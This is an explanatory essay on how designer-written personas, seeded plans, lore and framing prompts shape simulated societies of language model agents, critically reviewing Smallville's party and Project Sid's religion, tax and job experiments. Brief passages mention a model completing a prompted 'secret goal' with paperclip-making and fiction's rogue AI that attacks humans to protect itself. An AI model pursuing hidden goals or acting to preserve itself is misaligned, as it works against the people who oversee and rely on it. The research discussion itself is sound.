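# How assigned personas, background lore and framing prompts shape simulated agent societies

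## What designers write before a simulated society starts

An agent society is a group of language model agents that act and talk with each other over many steps. Social scientists use them to test ideas about how norms, rumours and cooperation spread. Some societies run in public, such as Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. A society set in a simulated place with houses and shops is called an agent town. In other societies, the agents only exchange posts.

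A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. It has no name, home or plans until somebody writes them down, so before a simulation starts, its designers write a biography for each agent, a description of the place, and sometimes a plan for one agent to pursue. When the agents later throw a party or found a religion, this may be partly due to what the designers wrote.

### From text to action and back

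The program around the model is the scaffold. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call it the harness in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, and define an agent of this kind as the model plus that code. At each step, the scaffold assembles a prompt from fixed text, retrieved memories and current observations, and the model continues the prompt. The scaffold then turns the continuation into an action or a line of speech, carries it out, and writes the result into the agent's memory, so the next prompt can include it.

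In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) published many of their prompts for Smallville, a town of 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT. They wrote one paragraph per agent. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, names his wife and son, and lists what he thinks of the neighbours. The scaffold split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each piece in John's memory, then added whatever he perceived afterwards to the same list.

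That list soon becomes too long for the prompt, so the scaffold scores every memory on how recently the agent last used it, how important it is, and how close its meaning is to the current situation. The model itself rates importance, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. The scaffold rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with equal weight, and copies the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. Retrieving a memory counts as using it, so memories that are retrieved often tend to be retrieved again.

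Many of the prompts also open with a short summary of the agent. To write it, the scaffold searches the agent's memory for "core characteristics", current occupation and feelings about recent progress, has the model condense the results, and reuses the summary until the next refresh. In one such prompt, the summary is followed by the time, John's current activity and what he has just seen, such as his son walking in the garden. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react. If the model answers that John could ask about his son's music, the scaffold prompts it again for the actual words. The scaffold also stores plans and reflections in memory. Reflections are general conclusions that the model draws from recent records two or three times a simulated day.

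Designers differ in how firmly they hold agents to the opening text. A Smallville biography is a starting point, and Park's team expected each agent's summary to change as it accumulated memories. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, controlled personas more tightly in their simulated social network. They took personas from real Moltbook accounts, put the display name, bio and up to five old posts into the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before everything else), and added a one-line reminder of the persona at every turn.

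### Four layers of text

The fixed text has four layers. The persona describes one agent's name, traits, biography and occupation. A seed is an intention, belief or mission that the designer gives to one or a few agents to watch it spread. Lore describes the world to the agents, including its places, history, laws and shared goals. The frame describes what kind of situation this is and what kind of being the agent is, such as a villager, an AI or a participant in a simulation. Here is a prompt for a village baker, invented for illustration and shorter than most real ones.

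| Sentence in the prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| You are a human being who lives in a small village. | Frame |
| Your name is Agnes Pohl, you are 52, and you are patient with people and stubborn about money. | Persona |
| You have baked the village's bread since your father retired. | Persona |
| Harrow End lies two days' walk from the nearest town, and its mill burned down last winter. | Lore |
| Every household has sworn to bring in the harvest together. | Lore |
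| You want to give a supper for the whole village on Saturday, and you have told nobody yet. | Seed |
| It is Thursday, 6 am, and Piet the carter has just walked into the shop. What do you do? | None: the scaffold fills this in at each step |

Designers rarely separate the layers this cleanly in real prompts, and some sentences belong to two of them. Agnes's job as a baker is part of her persona, but it also implies a shop, an oven, morning customers and probably money, none of which the lore mentions. The harvest oath is written as lore but also works as an instruction. It appears in every villager's prompt, and an agent playing a villager in good standing will turn up in the fields.

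A name can also add background that the designers didn't write. One Smallville agent described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, because the model associated his name with the eighteenth-century economist. A line of biography can also seed later behaviour. Maria Lopez's description gave her a crush on Klaus, and she invited him to the Smallville party.

The scaffold's wording is easy to overlook. Smallville's prompts included the date, February 13, which alone makes Valentine's Day a more likely topic. They also included a question about what an "appropriate reaction" would be, and that phrase presumably favours civil reactions. Neither sentence is part of a character or place description, so an experimenter who varies only the biographies will leave both unchanged.

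### Why one sentence can go a long way

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The designer's sentence is among those earlier tokens, so it affects every word Agnes produces. Even her replies to Piet about flour have to fit a text that opened by calling her stubborn about money.

The sentence is also repeated each time an agent acts. In Roytburg and Ippolito's largest runs, 30 per cent of the 40 agents acted at each of 100 steps, which makes about 1,200 turns, each with a persona in the prompt. A small change in the odds adds up when it recurs that often in the same direction. Lore has a further advantage over persona because it influences all the agents at once, and none of them has a different version of events to set against it.

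Agents then repeat the designers' text to each other. The summary of Eddy Lin, John's son, describes him as a music student working on a composition for class, and his plan for the day sets aside the afternoon for composing. In the morning he tells his father about the piece, and when his mother asks about him, his father tells her. All three agents now remember the composition as something the family talked about, and their memories don't record whether a designer or an agent introduced it. Reflection can turn these memories into a general statement about Eddy's character, which can then be retrieved for later prompts.

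An agent's behaviour depends on the underlying model as well as the opening text. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the same personas among five models to measure the influence of each. From an agent's vocabulary and phrasing, they could identify its persona 33 per cent of the time, 14 times the rate of chance, and its model 92 per cent of the time. Persona accounted for 8.6 per cent of the variation in comments per post when two models shared the network and 5.6 per cent when four did, while the model's share rose from 10.2 to 31.7 per cent. Popularity is a narrow measure and all five models were mid-sized, so I would not apply the exact proportions to a simulated village. The result does rule out the assumption that an agent's biography fully determines its behaviour. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, add that varied personas do not guarantee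 varied behaviour, because models tend towards an "average persona".

### Language models as role-players

Role-play is the usual explanation for why a text predictor behaves like the baker its prompt describes. The idea goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who took some of their vocabulary from a 2022 forum essay by a writer who signs as Janus. They observed that a dialogue prompt opens with a preamble that sets a scene and describes a part, much as a play script does. The model has to continue the text in a way that fits its training data, and the most plausible continuation is whatever a person matching the description would say next, so the system plays that person.

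They add that an actor studies one character in advance, whereas the model maintains a distribution of characters compatible with the text so far. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A model that claims to be thinking of an object has not picked one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, a different object may come out. Agnes is likewise a range of possible bakers, and everything she says narrows it, so two runs that start from the same prompt can produce quite different women. The conversation can also extend or overwrite the designer's description, which is necessarily brief.

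The characters a model can play come from its training text, which includes novels, screenplays and news reports. Shanahan and colleagues gave the example of the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself, which a suitable prompt will evoke because the character is so common in science fiction. On this account, a frame that casts the agents as AIs draws on different stories than one that casts them as villagers.

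Their paper dealt with base models, which have learned only to predict text, and said it was unclear how further training affects the metaphor. That is a serious gap, since Smallville already ran on a model with such training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to fill it. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training then refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about a secret goal, the model completed the thought with making paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in stories of AI takeover. This evidence is persuasive because the model's training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal. They remain unsure how complete their account is, especially whether anything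 besides the Assistant character steers the model's behaviour.

Other work has looked for the Assistant character inside the models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the internal activations for different personas and finds that the main direction of variation matches the difference between the Assistant and the other personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, while base models cannot, and links this ability to the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) concludes that the Assistant is no longer one fleeting role among many.

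A designer who writes Agnes is therefore writing over a character that is already there. Park's team saw a similar effect in 2023, when they found their villagers' conversation overly formal and attributed it to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Even when the persona holds, it doesn't determine behaviour on its own. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and uses persona and situation together to predict what the speaker does. Lore and frame supply the situation, so changing either can alter what Agnes does even if her persona stays the same.

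### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose a party, a religion or a division of labour appears. Would it have appeared without the text that names it?

In some cases the text specified the outcome. Agnes's prompt includes a supper on Saturday, so if the village holds one, the agents have carried out a plan. That takes working memory and coordination, but the supper itself is not a discovery. In other cases the text made the outcome likely without naming it. If the supper is removed from the prompt but the harvest oath remains, a common meal is still an easy continuation for a village that does things together. The remaining possibility is that the interaction produced the outcome. With both sentences removed, Agnes has unsold bread, Piet has a cask of cider, and after several conversations the villagers share a meal that no prompt contained or hinted at.

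Designers can write one part of an event and leave another part to the agents. Smallville's designers wrote the intention to hold a party but left the guest list open. In Project Sid, a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft, some agents started out as priests, so the existence of a religion and how it spread need separate explanations.

To tell the answers apart, researchers use ablation, which means removing or neutralising one component and comparing the outcome with that of the full system. They compare runs, each of which is one complete history of a simulated society from its starting conditions. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which a supper takes place when the supper sentence is included, and p₀ the share when it is left out. If the sentence specified the supper, p₁ should be high and p₀ close to zero. If it only raised the odds, p₀ will be lower than p₁ but well above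 zero. If it made no difference, the two will be about equal. A single run of each kind is weak evidence because, as van Duijn and colleagues warn, a small variation in one agent's output can change the course of the whole simulation. Having 25 agents in the run does not help, since they all influence each other. If a sentence of lore matters only under a particular frame, researchers need a factorial design, which tests combinations of layers.

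Park and colleagues ran their full system for two simulated days, then cut off parts of the agents' memory only during interviews, because fresh simulations would have drifted into states too different to compare. This was a sensible way to test whether memory makes answers more believable, but it doesn't show what the town would have done if the designers had written something else.

Deleting a sentence from a prompt may not remove what it conveyed, either. Wu and colleagues point out that models can infer a scenario from their training data even after researchers strip the identifying details. For example, a model may still assume that Harrow End holds a supper after that detail is cut, because the prompt still describes a village at harvest time.

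The same difficulty arises when p₀ and p₁ are equal. Village suppers are common in human writing, so the model may have drawn one from its training data. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "thin line between emergence and retrieval" and apply the caution to Project Sid, whose farmers, miners and guards are roles that appear often in any large training set. To credit the interaction, researchers also need to run the same agents with the same text but no contact between them. If Agnes, alone with her prompt, proposes a village supper as often as the connected village holds one, the conversations do not explain the supper.

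## The seeded party and election in Smallville

The Smallville party began at 5 pm on a simulated Valentine's Day in 2023, at Hobbs Cafe. Researchers from Stanford and Google had spent about a year building the system described in *Generative Agents*. Running its 25 agents for two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. According to *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers suggested a party to one character, who invited friends and acquaintances, "many of whom showed up". *Generative Agents* reports that five of the twelve invited agents came.

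Smallville resembles the computer game The Sims and has a café, a pub, a park, a college and some houses. Each agent started with its biography and a list of the places it already knew. The scaffold managed each agent's memories, generated reflections from them and planned the agent's day.

The researchers added planning because the model could choose a plausible action for a single moment but did poorly over a whole day. When they asked it what Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, would do at different times, it had him eat lunch at 12, at 12:30 and again at 1. The scaffold therefore has the model outline each day in five to eight blocks, then divide them into hours and then into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. An agent can change its plan in response to events.

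Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. The scaffold shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks for three questions those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and has the model draw conclusions that cite the supporting records. Without reflection, Klaus chose to spend an hour with a dorm neighbour he only passed in the corridor, because that name came up most often. With reflection, he chose Maria Lopez, who shares his interest in research.

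To attend the party, an agent has to hear the invitation, retrieve it from memory later and put it into its plan for the 14th.

### What the designers planted

The designers planted three things: a party, a candidacy and a crush.

| Agent | What the designers wrote | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Isabella Rodriguez | She intends to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe on February 14, from 5 to 7 pm | She invites friends and customers, gathers materials, decorates the café the day before and asks Maria to help |
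| Sam Moore | He is running for mayor | He tells Tom Moreno at the grocery store, and other agents discuss his chances |
| Maria Lopez | She has a crush on Klaus | She helps to decorate and invites Klaus that night, and both of them come |

The paper's abstract credits the party to "a single user-specified notion", though the body of the paper also acknowledges Maria's crush.

Other lines in the agents' descriptions helped less directly. John Lin's biography says that he and Tom like to discuss local politics and that John thinks Sam is a kind man, so their conversation about Sam's chances, which *Generative Agents* uses to illustrate the spread of his news, follows an interest the designers gave them. Isabella was also well placed to host. Her description, reproduced in a tutorial on *Generative Agents*, makes her a "friendly, outgoing, hospitable" café owner who loves to make people feel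 welcome. Many agents went to her café for lunch, so she met potential guests without seeking them out.

Isabella unsurprisingly took up the plan. Users of Smallville could also speak to an agent as its "inner voice", and when a user told John this way that he would run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son. The behavior of agents who had no such instruction and could learn of the party only from someone else is more interesting evidence.

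### How far the news travelled

After two game days, the researchers asked all 25 agents whether they knew of a Valentine's Day party and who was running for mayor. At the start, only Isabella had known about the party and only Sam about his candidacy. By the end, twelve agents (48 per cent) knew about the party and eight (32 per cent) about the candidacy. The researchers checked the memory of each agent that claimed to know and found the conversation where it had heard the news, so none had made it up.

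The paper gives twelve as both the number of agents who knew about the party, which should include Isabella, and the number invited, which should not. Later work sometimes cites 13, the total if she is counted separately.

The interviews may also have missed some agents who had heard the news. Rajiv Patel said he hadn't followed the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom was unsure whether there was a party but remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The check for invented knowledge covered only whether an agent had heard the news, not any details the agent added. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, then claimed he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

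To measure relationships, the researchers asked each agent about every other agent and counted a pair as connected if each knew of the other. With |V| agents and |E| connected pairs, the density of the network is 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)). Over the simulation, density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from roughly 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Six of the 453 answers about other agents (1.3 per cent) were invented. This is a weak test of a relationship, though, because two agents who had introduced themselves in the park would count as connected.

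Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. The researchers interviewed the other seven, and three cited conflicting commitments, such as Rajiv's upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to attend. People do this too, but an agent may do it simply because the invitation was missing from the prompt used to generate its plan for the day. The results cover how news of Sam's candidacy spread, but they don't include a mayoral vote.

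All these figures come from one run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) identifies reliance on single runs as a critical limitation of earlier generative simulations, because it rules out any estimate of uncertainty. That study ran its own simulated technology forum 30 times with identical settings. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review, found that 8 of 29 papers checked how something spreads through a network, often against real human patterns. Smallville has no such human comparison, so nobody can say whether 48 per cent is realistic for a small town.

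### Ablations in the interview room

*Generative Agents* used ablations to test how believable its agents were in conversation. After the full two-day run, the researchers asked the agents 25 questions about themselves and their memories, plans, reactions and reflections. They generated answers with the full scaffold and with three reduced versions, and had crowdworkers write another set in character. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the answers to five of the questions. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating game players from their results.

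| What the agent could draw on | Believability score |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker's answer | 22.95 |
| None of the three | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. The researchers put the gap between the full scaffold and the version with no memory at eight standard deviations, but the standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a score and shrinks as evaluators are added, so it doesn't describe how much the answers varied.

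The scores show that the modules improve an agent's answers. Without reflection, Maria could not think of a birthday present for Wolfgang Schulz despite many conversations with him, but with it she suggested books on music composition.

They do little to explain why the party happened, since every interview drew on the same two days, with all the biographies and seeds in place. The researchers argued, plausibly, that this shared history makes the modules look less valuable than they are, but it remains unclear whether fewer guests would have come to the café if the agents had lacked the reflection module. Evaluators also judged believability, and an agent can score well on that by convincingly playing a stock café owner.

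### A familiar script

The researchers' case for Smallville rests on how little of the party they scripted. In an ordinary game, designers would have to script it for dozens of characters. The researchers instead gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a party, and the plan could have failed at many points. She might have forgotten to invite anyone, or her guests might have forgotten the invitation or decided to stay at home. *Generative Agents* calls the resulting behaviour "emergent rather than pre-programmed".

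But a Valentine's party is among the most familiar events a designer could choose. Many stories include a host who decorates the room and a young woman who finally asks out the man she secretly likes. A language model trained on such stories can supply each step without working anything out. Its training to be helpful also makes its agents likely to agree to what others propose. Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to the party, and Isabella rarely refused, although neither suited her character. She later said she was very interested in literature.

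I think the objection is right about the content of the party but not about its coordination. Familiarity with parties explains why Isabella decorates and why Maria asks Klaus. It doesn't explain how Klaus knows that this party is at Hobbs Cafe, which the researchers could trace to a conversation. Smallville therefore shows that agents with separate memories can pass on an arrangement and sometimes keep it, but it provides no evidence that they would invent the custom of holding a party.

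Repeated runs without Isabella's seeded plan would help show how much the party depended on it. Some runs might produce a Valentine's party anyway, since the prompts would still include the date and a hospitable café owner. If many did, the seed mostly determined who hosted the party and when.

An unfamiliar event would test how much the party's familiarity helped news of it spread. Suppose Isabella wants her neighbours to bring an empty jar to the café at 6:40 in the morning and stand in silence for ten minutes. No common story would lead an agent to do this, so one that arrives with a jar has almost certainly heard about the plan. If this news spread as far as news of the party did, familiarity would matter little for transmission. If the agents turned the plan into an ordinary breakfast, the model would be replacing the designer's event with a more familiar one.

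### Later versions of the town

Later studies have changed the model, the event and the news, but none of those described here removed the host's plan. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), Isabella has to host a coffee tasting at 3 pm on February 14. With the original model, she invites nobody, another agent spreads the wrong details, and no one comes. After the model is trained on preferences between individual steps of behaviour, she tells people about the event and they pass it on. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. Still, the failed run shows that giving an agent a plan for a familiar event, such as a coffee tasting, does not guarantee that the event will happen.

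The kind of news also matters. One paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that generative agents resisted spreading information, true or false, "without deliberate encouragement". A party provides that encouragement, because a host needs guests. The same paper found that the simulation framework could accidentally leak private information to an agent, so it is important to trace each claim to a conversation, as the Smallville researchers did.

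*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) tests how much of the town is needed to reproduce its results. The researchers had the language model DeepSeek decide whether an agent would pass on the invitation and whether it would attend. They fitted a probability curve to each set of decisions, then let the news spread through a network of 25 agents for two simulated days. With about six acquaintances per agent, 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 came, close to the original result. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, the news reached all 25.

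The match is loose because it depends on the assumed network. The news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances and about 19 when each had ten. Smallville's published densities imply an average of four acquaintances at the start and nearly 18 at the end, so an average of six is plausible for only part of the run. Still, if a model built from two probabilities and a network can come this close to the headline counts, those counts are weak evidence that biographies, reflections and daily plans contributed much to the spread.

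Changing the background lore can alter a seeded intention. *Infected Smallville* (2025) added news of a swine flu epidemic to the simulation. In one run, Isabella still has the party in her plan for the 14th, but she first arranges to meet Maria to decide whether to hold, change or postpone it in light of the epidemic. This is one agent's plan in one run, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size.

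Evidence on personality descriptions is thinner, and the closest recent experiment took place outside Smallville. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) gave pairs of agents Myers-Briggs types, from a popular but disputed system of 16 personalities. They generated 225 dialogues with each of six versions of two small models, then used three other language models to identify the types from the text. Extra training on personality-labelled writing did not make the agents better at playing their types than a prompt alone. The judging models' answers often differed, so the finding is tentative. In one of the three scenarios, the prompt also had one neighbour wear a mask and the other refuse, giving them something to quarrel about whatever their personalities.

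A direct test in Smallville would keep Isabella's party plan but rewrite her as shy and reluctant to entertain. Counting her invitations would be safer than rating how shy she sounds, because the judges agreed so poorly about personality in dialogue.

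## Assigned priests, tax campaigners and village goals in Project Sid

In 2024 the startup Altera (now Fundamental Research Labs) built agent societies much larger than Smallville in Minecraft, a game whose players gather materials, craft tools and build. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on whole societies, about religion, taxes and jobs. In each experiment, the designers wrote part of the outcome into the prompts. They wrote in the most for religion and the least for jobs, where thirty agents with the same biography ended up doing different work.

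The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, inside a scaffold of ten modules that work at the same time. One module stores memories, another sets goals, and another forms impressions of other agents. A central controller makes decisions from a filtered summary of the other modules' output. Yang told Mitchell (2025), for *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, that such modules can all be language models with different prompts, so that one role-plays planning and another role-plays working out what somebody else thinks. The filter let Altera shape an agent's behaviour without changing its biography. If the designers always let social information through to the controller, the agent becomes very sociable, whatever its persona.

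### Twenty priests in Meadowbrook

The religion results come from a single run of 500 agents that lasted two and a half hours. Altera also ran societies of more than 1,000 agents, the number in most headlines, but these overloaded the Minecraft server and agents sometimes stopped responding. In the 500-agent run, the designers placed 33 agents in each of six towns and 302 in the countryside between them. A language model wrote most of the personas. Nona's, for example, describes her in three sentences as a laid-back procrastinator who would rather relax than work.

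Twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook were assigned personas as priests of Pastafarianism, a real parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. *Project Sid* prints the persona for one of them, Norman, which describes him as "a passionate Pastafarian who is seeking to convert others". He cannot help inviting people to join, is good at presenting their interests as reasons to do so, and is determined to reach as many people as possible. The persona gives him no job, family or opinions about anything else, so it steers almost any conversation towards the church.

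If the twenty priests were among the 33 agents placed in the town, as the methods section implies, three in five agents in Meadowbrook were missionaries. Like every agent, Norman had the names and coordinates of all six towns in his memory, so he knew where to find an audience. He and his listeners all ran on GPT-4o, whose training data almost certainly included material about Pastafarianism. An agent that heard the name once could therefore elaborate on the doctrine without a priest explaining it.

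To count converts, Altera searched the agents' speech for keywords. It counted an agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Both counts rose steadily and had not levelled off after two hours. The area within earshot of a convert also grew as priests and converts walked to other towns.

The search could count an agent as a convert for mentioning a religion, even if the agent didn't believe in it. If Nona had told Norman that she had no interest in his Spaghetti Monster, she would have been counted as a direct convert. Agents could also move up the scale, from unconverted to indirect to direct, but never down, so the total could never fall and an agent that lost interest remained a convert until the end.

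The keyword count does have merits. Anyone can repeat it, and it doesn't rely on another language model to judge who sounds devout. Altera also recorded when each convert first heard a keyword, so the spread of the words can be traced, as it could for Smallville's party invitations. Minecraft has no pasta, so a stray mention is less likely than it would be in a real town, though the paper's example of a typical agent error is a villager who claims to be eating a bagel that doesn't exist. Some converts also went beyond a polite reply to a priest and kept using the keywords often.

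To show belief, an agent would have to do more than use religious words. It might bring up the church when no priest is nearby, or turn down a trade because of the church. As one reader commented under Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*, Minecraft has no rule for founding a religion and gives players no benefit for belonging to one, so nothing in the game itself shows that someone has joined.

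Altera reports no run without priests, but this matters less than it may seem because such a run would be unlikely to produce Pastafarians. The designers specified the religion, and the open question is how much it spread because the priests were told to preach it. Replacing some of the priests with believers who discuss their faith only when asked would help answer this, as would using an invented religion that GPT-4o had never read about. A properly controlled experiment would vary both the instructions and the religion.

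Relying on a single run is a weakness here, as it was in Smallville. The narrator of Altera's launch video, quoted by Slashdot, said, "We run these worlds every day, and they're always different". The company's introduction, *What is Project Sid?*, gives a reason. In one scenario, a queen delegated tasks to managers, who delegated them to workers, and one agent's failure to communicate sent the whole group further and further from the original goal.

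A single run is more reliable for some measures than for others. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one world of 50 agents ten times and found that 32 of 37 measures of the society stayed stable. Regional homophily, the preference for contacts in one's own region, was among the five that did not. Their agents used a different model, had no assigned goals and met on social media platforms, so the result applies only loosely to Minecraft. It suggests that the general rise in pasta talk is more reliable than any difference between two towns.

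### The list of spontaneous memes

Altera used the same run to study cultural memes. *Project Sid* describes these as open-ended concepts "spontaneously generated by agents", in contrast to the religion, which the designers introduced. The appendix lists thirteen memes, starting with the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings. Later entries include dance parties, talent shows, gardening projects and meditation circles.

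The first two entries clearly trace to the priests. Altera could have removed Norman and his colleagues, or at least their vocabulary, from the data before looking for spontaneous culture. The list may not be ordered by how common each meme was, so the priests' share of the total is unknown.

The last entry, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", is a habit of concentrating too much on one resource, and the appendix labels it an error pattern. It probably made the list because Altera had a language model summarise the agents' goals and told it to act as a behaviour analyst, looking for reasoning errors and loops as well as memes and themes. The researchers then searched for the resulting keywords. The main text describes the source as conversations, but the methods section describes it as goals. The difference matters because an agent can intend to hold a dance party without mentioning it to anyone.

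Agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about the environment, and those in Clearwater liked pranks. Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* called these two interests "almost entirely emergent". They may be emergent, but the lore and personas could also explain them. The agents' memories placed Woodhaven in a forest, and its name also suggests one, which gave them a reason to talk about the environment. The language model that wrote the personas may also have made a few Clearwater agents fond of practical jokes. An easy check would have been to count the personas that mentioned nature or jokes before the run began.

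Townspeople also produced more memes per head than country dwellers. This is better evidence of interaction, because Altera assigned personalities at random to everyone except the priests, and the two groups differed mainly in how many neighbours they had. But if the count came from speech, it would be lower in the countryside because agents there had fewer people to talk to, even if ideas passed between them just as easily.

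### Three campaigners and a constitution

Altera wrote the tax experiment's starting constitution, which required agents to put 20 per cent of their possessions into a community chest. Each run had 25 constituents with different occupations, three campaigners (the paper calls them influencers) and an election manager. The designers placed the election manager far from the village and told it not to take any actions. Each run lasted twenty minutes and followed a fixed timetable.

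| Time in seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 600 | Five tax seasons at the 20 per cent rate, each with a 20-second window for paying |
| 300 | Constituents and campaigners comment on the constitution |
| 360 | The election manager turns the comments into amendments |
| 420 | Constituents vote yes, no or abstain on each amendment |
| 480 | The election manager counts the votes and applies the result |
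| 600 | All agents receive the new constitution, and five more tax seasons follow |

Altera left out police to avoid the work of building agents that could enforce the law. The constituents still paid about 20 per cent, but this may not reflect civic spirit, because they may have had little reason to evade the tax. The only public constituent persona, Builder Axel's, consists of four sentences about building and buying materials, and none of them gives him a reason to withhold his planks. In several runs, the village guard decided to stand watch over the tax chests, which no tax law required but which fits the stereotype of his occupation.

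The campaigners' personas are far more specific. Thorin, a warrior and community leader, believes that 20 per cent is incredibly high and that the rate "should be around 5-10%". His persona includes an instruction to approach other agents and win their support. Lira, a miner on the other side, wants at least 25 per cent and considers it selfish not to pay. In the anti-tax run that *Project Sid* describes in detail, the amended law set the rate at 5 to 10 per cent, the same range as in Thorin's persona, and average payments fell from 20 to 9 per cent.

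Those figures could have reached the ballot without Thorin persuading anybody. The campaigners sent in comments along with the constituents, and the election manager was instructed to write amendments that reflected all the opinions it received. Agents were also asked for comments on what should change and what limits them, which presupposes that something should change. The lower rate still needed the constituents' votes, and Altera reports that their comments and votes leaned towards whichever side was campaigning, which suggests the conversations had some effect. Every run had three campaigners, so it is unknown how the constituents would have voted without any.

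Altera ran each configuration four times and included two controls. In one, the agents commented as before but the constitution could not change. Payments then stayed level with either kind of campaigner, which rules out a drift over time and the possibility that campaigners talked people into paying less regardless of the law. The agents were following the written rate. The control cannot show whether the rate was rewritten in the other runs because campaigners persuaded voters or because they submitted comments themselves. To test that, Altera would have needed some campaigners who could talk to voters but not submit comments, and others who could submit comments but not talk to voters.

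The second control kept the constitution open to amendment but removed the social, goal and grounding modules. Payments then rose after the amendment whether the campaigners wanted higher or lower taxes, so an anti-tax campaign lowered payments only with the full scaffold. But the researchers removed several modules at once, so the result doesn't identify which one mattered, and they don't explain why payments rose. The comparison also doesn't show how strong the personas were, since Thorin and Lira had the same instructions in both versions.

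The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of tax campaigner. Altera kept the village, law and timetable the same and changed the personas of three of the 29 agents, and the tax rate moved in opposite directions. Four runs on each side is a small sample, but clearly better than one. The error bars in the charts of individual runs are less informative because the 25 constituents influenced each other.

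This is strong evidence that a few sentences in a few prompts can redirect a society's laws, but much weaker evidence that agents can govern themselves, since Altera wrote the constitution, scheduled the vote and chose the opinions of the most active citizens. An earlier demonstration relied even more on material from outside the simulation. According to CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft*, Altera created one society under a leader modelled on Donald Trump and another under a leader modelled on Kamala Harris. The first voted for more police, and the second for criminal justice reform and an end to the death penalty. A language model trained on news coverage would associate these policies with these names before the agents debated anything.

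### Thirty villagers with one biography

The designers' text explains less of what happened in the third experiment. Altera put 30 agents in a village for twenty minutes and gave them all the same two traits: they were independent and preferred to work alone, and they were expressive and let others know what they were doing. The agents also shared the goal of surviving and creating an efficient village, and had the same memories of where to find the market, the pasture, the forest, the cave and the farmland.

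Every five to ten seconds, the scaffold prompted each agent to choose a smaller goal that served the shared one. The prompt listed what the other agents were doing. After the simulation, GPT-4o labeled each agent with a job title based on its goals, taken in sets of five. For example, an agent whose goals repeatedly concerned the food supply was labeled a farmer.

The villagers divided the work among themselves, becoming farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their role. The researchers measured the variety of roles with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents in role i. Entropy is zero if all 30 agents are farmers, and for a given number of roles it is highest when the agents are spread evenly among them. When Altera removed the social awareness module, so that agents could no longer work out what others were doing, the villagers chose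 similar roles and kept changing them.

The villagers had the same biography, so it cannot explain why one farmed and another mined. They needed to know about each other to take up different jobs. This comes close to the no-contact comparison that the village supper needed, and of the three experiments it gives the best evidence that interaction matters.

The designers still contributed a good deal to these roles. Every agent's memory included five places that suggested jobs, such as farmland for a farmer and a cave full of ore for a miner. The model also knew these jobs from its training data, as van Duijn and colleagues warned. And the prompt told agents to keep their current goal unless they had completed it, which encourages stable roles. That instruction cannot be the whole explanation if the agents without the social module also received it, because their roles were unstable.

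The job titles also call for caution. *Project Sid* classes one agent that spent its time on advanced farming techniques as an engineer, but acknowledges that it could equally have been called a farmer. The prompt for goals forbade agents to become builders because they lacked the skills to build, yet the paper's account of what each role did includes builders. The agents' actions do give the titles some support. Fishers made fishing rods and boats, farmers gathered seeds and prepared the land, and agents labelled as artists picked flowers. Most of these actions were largely confined to one role.

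Altera then changed the one sentence that stated the village's goal and kept the traits, places and scaffold the same. One set of villages had a military goal and another an artistic one. Altera ran each version three times.

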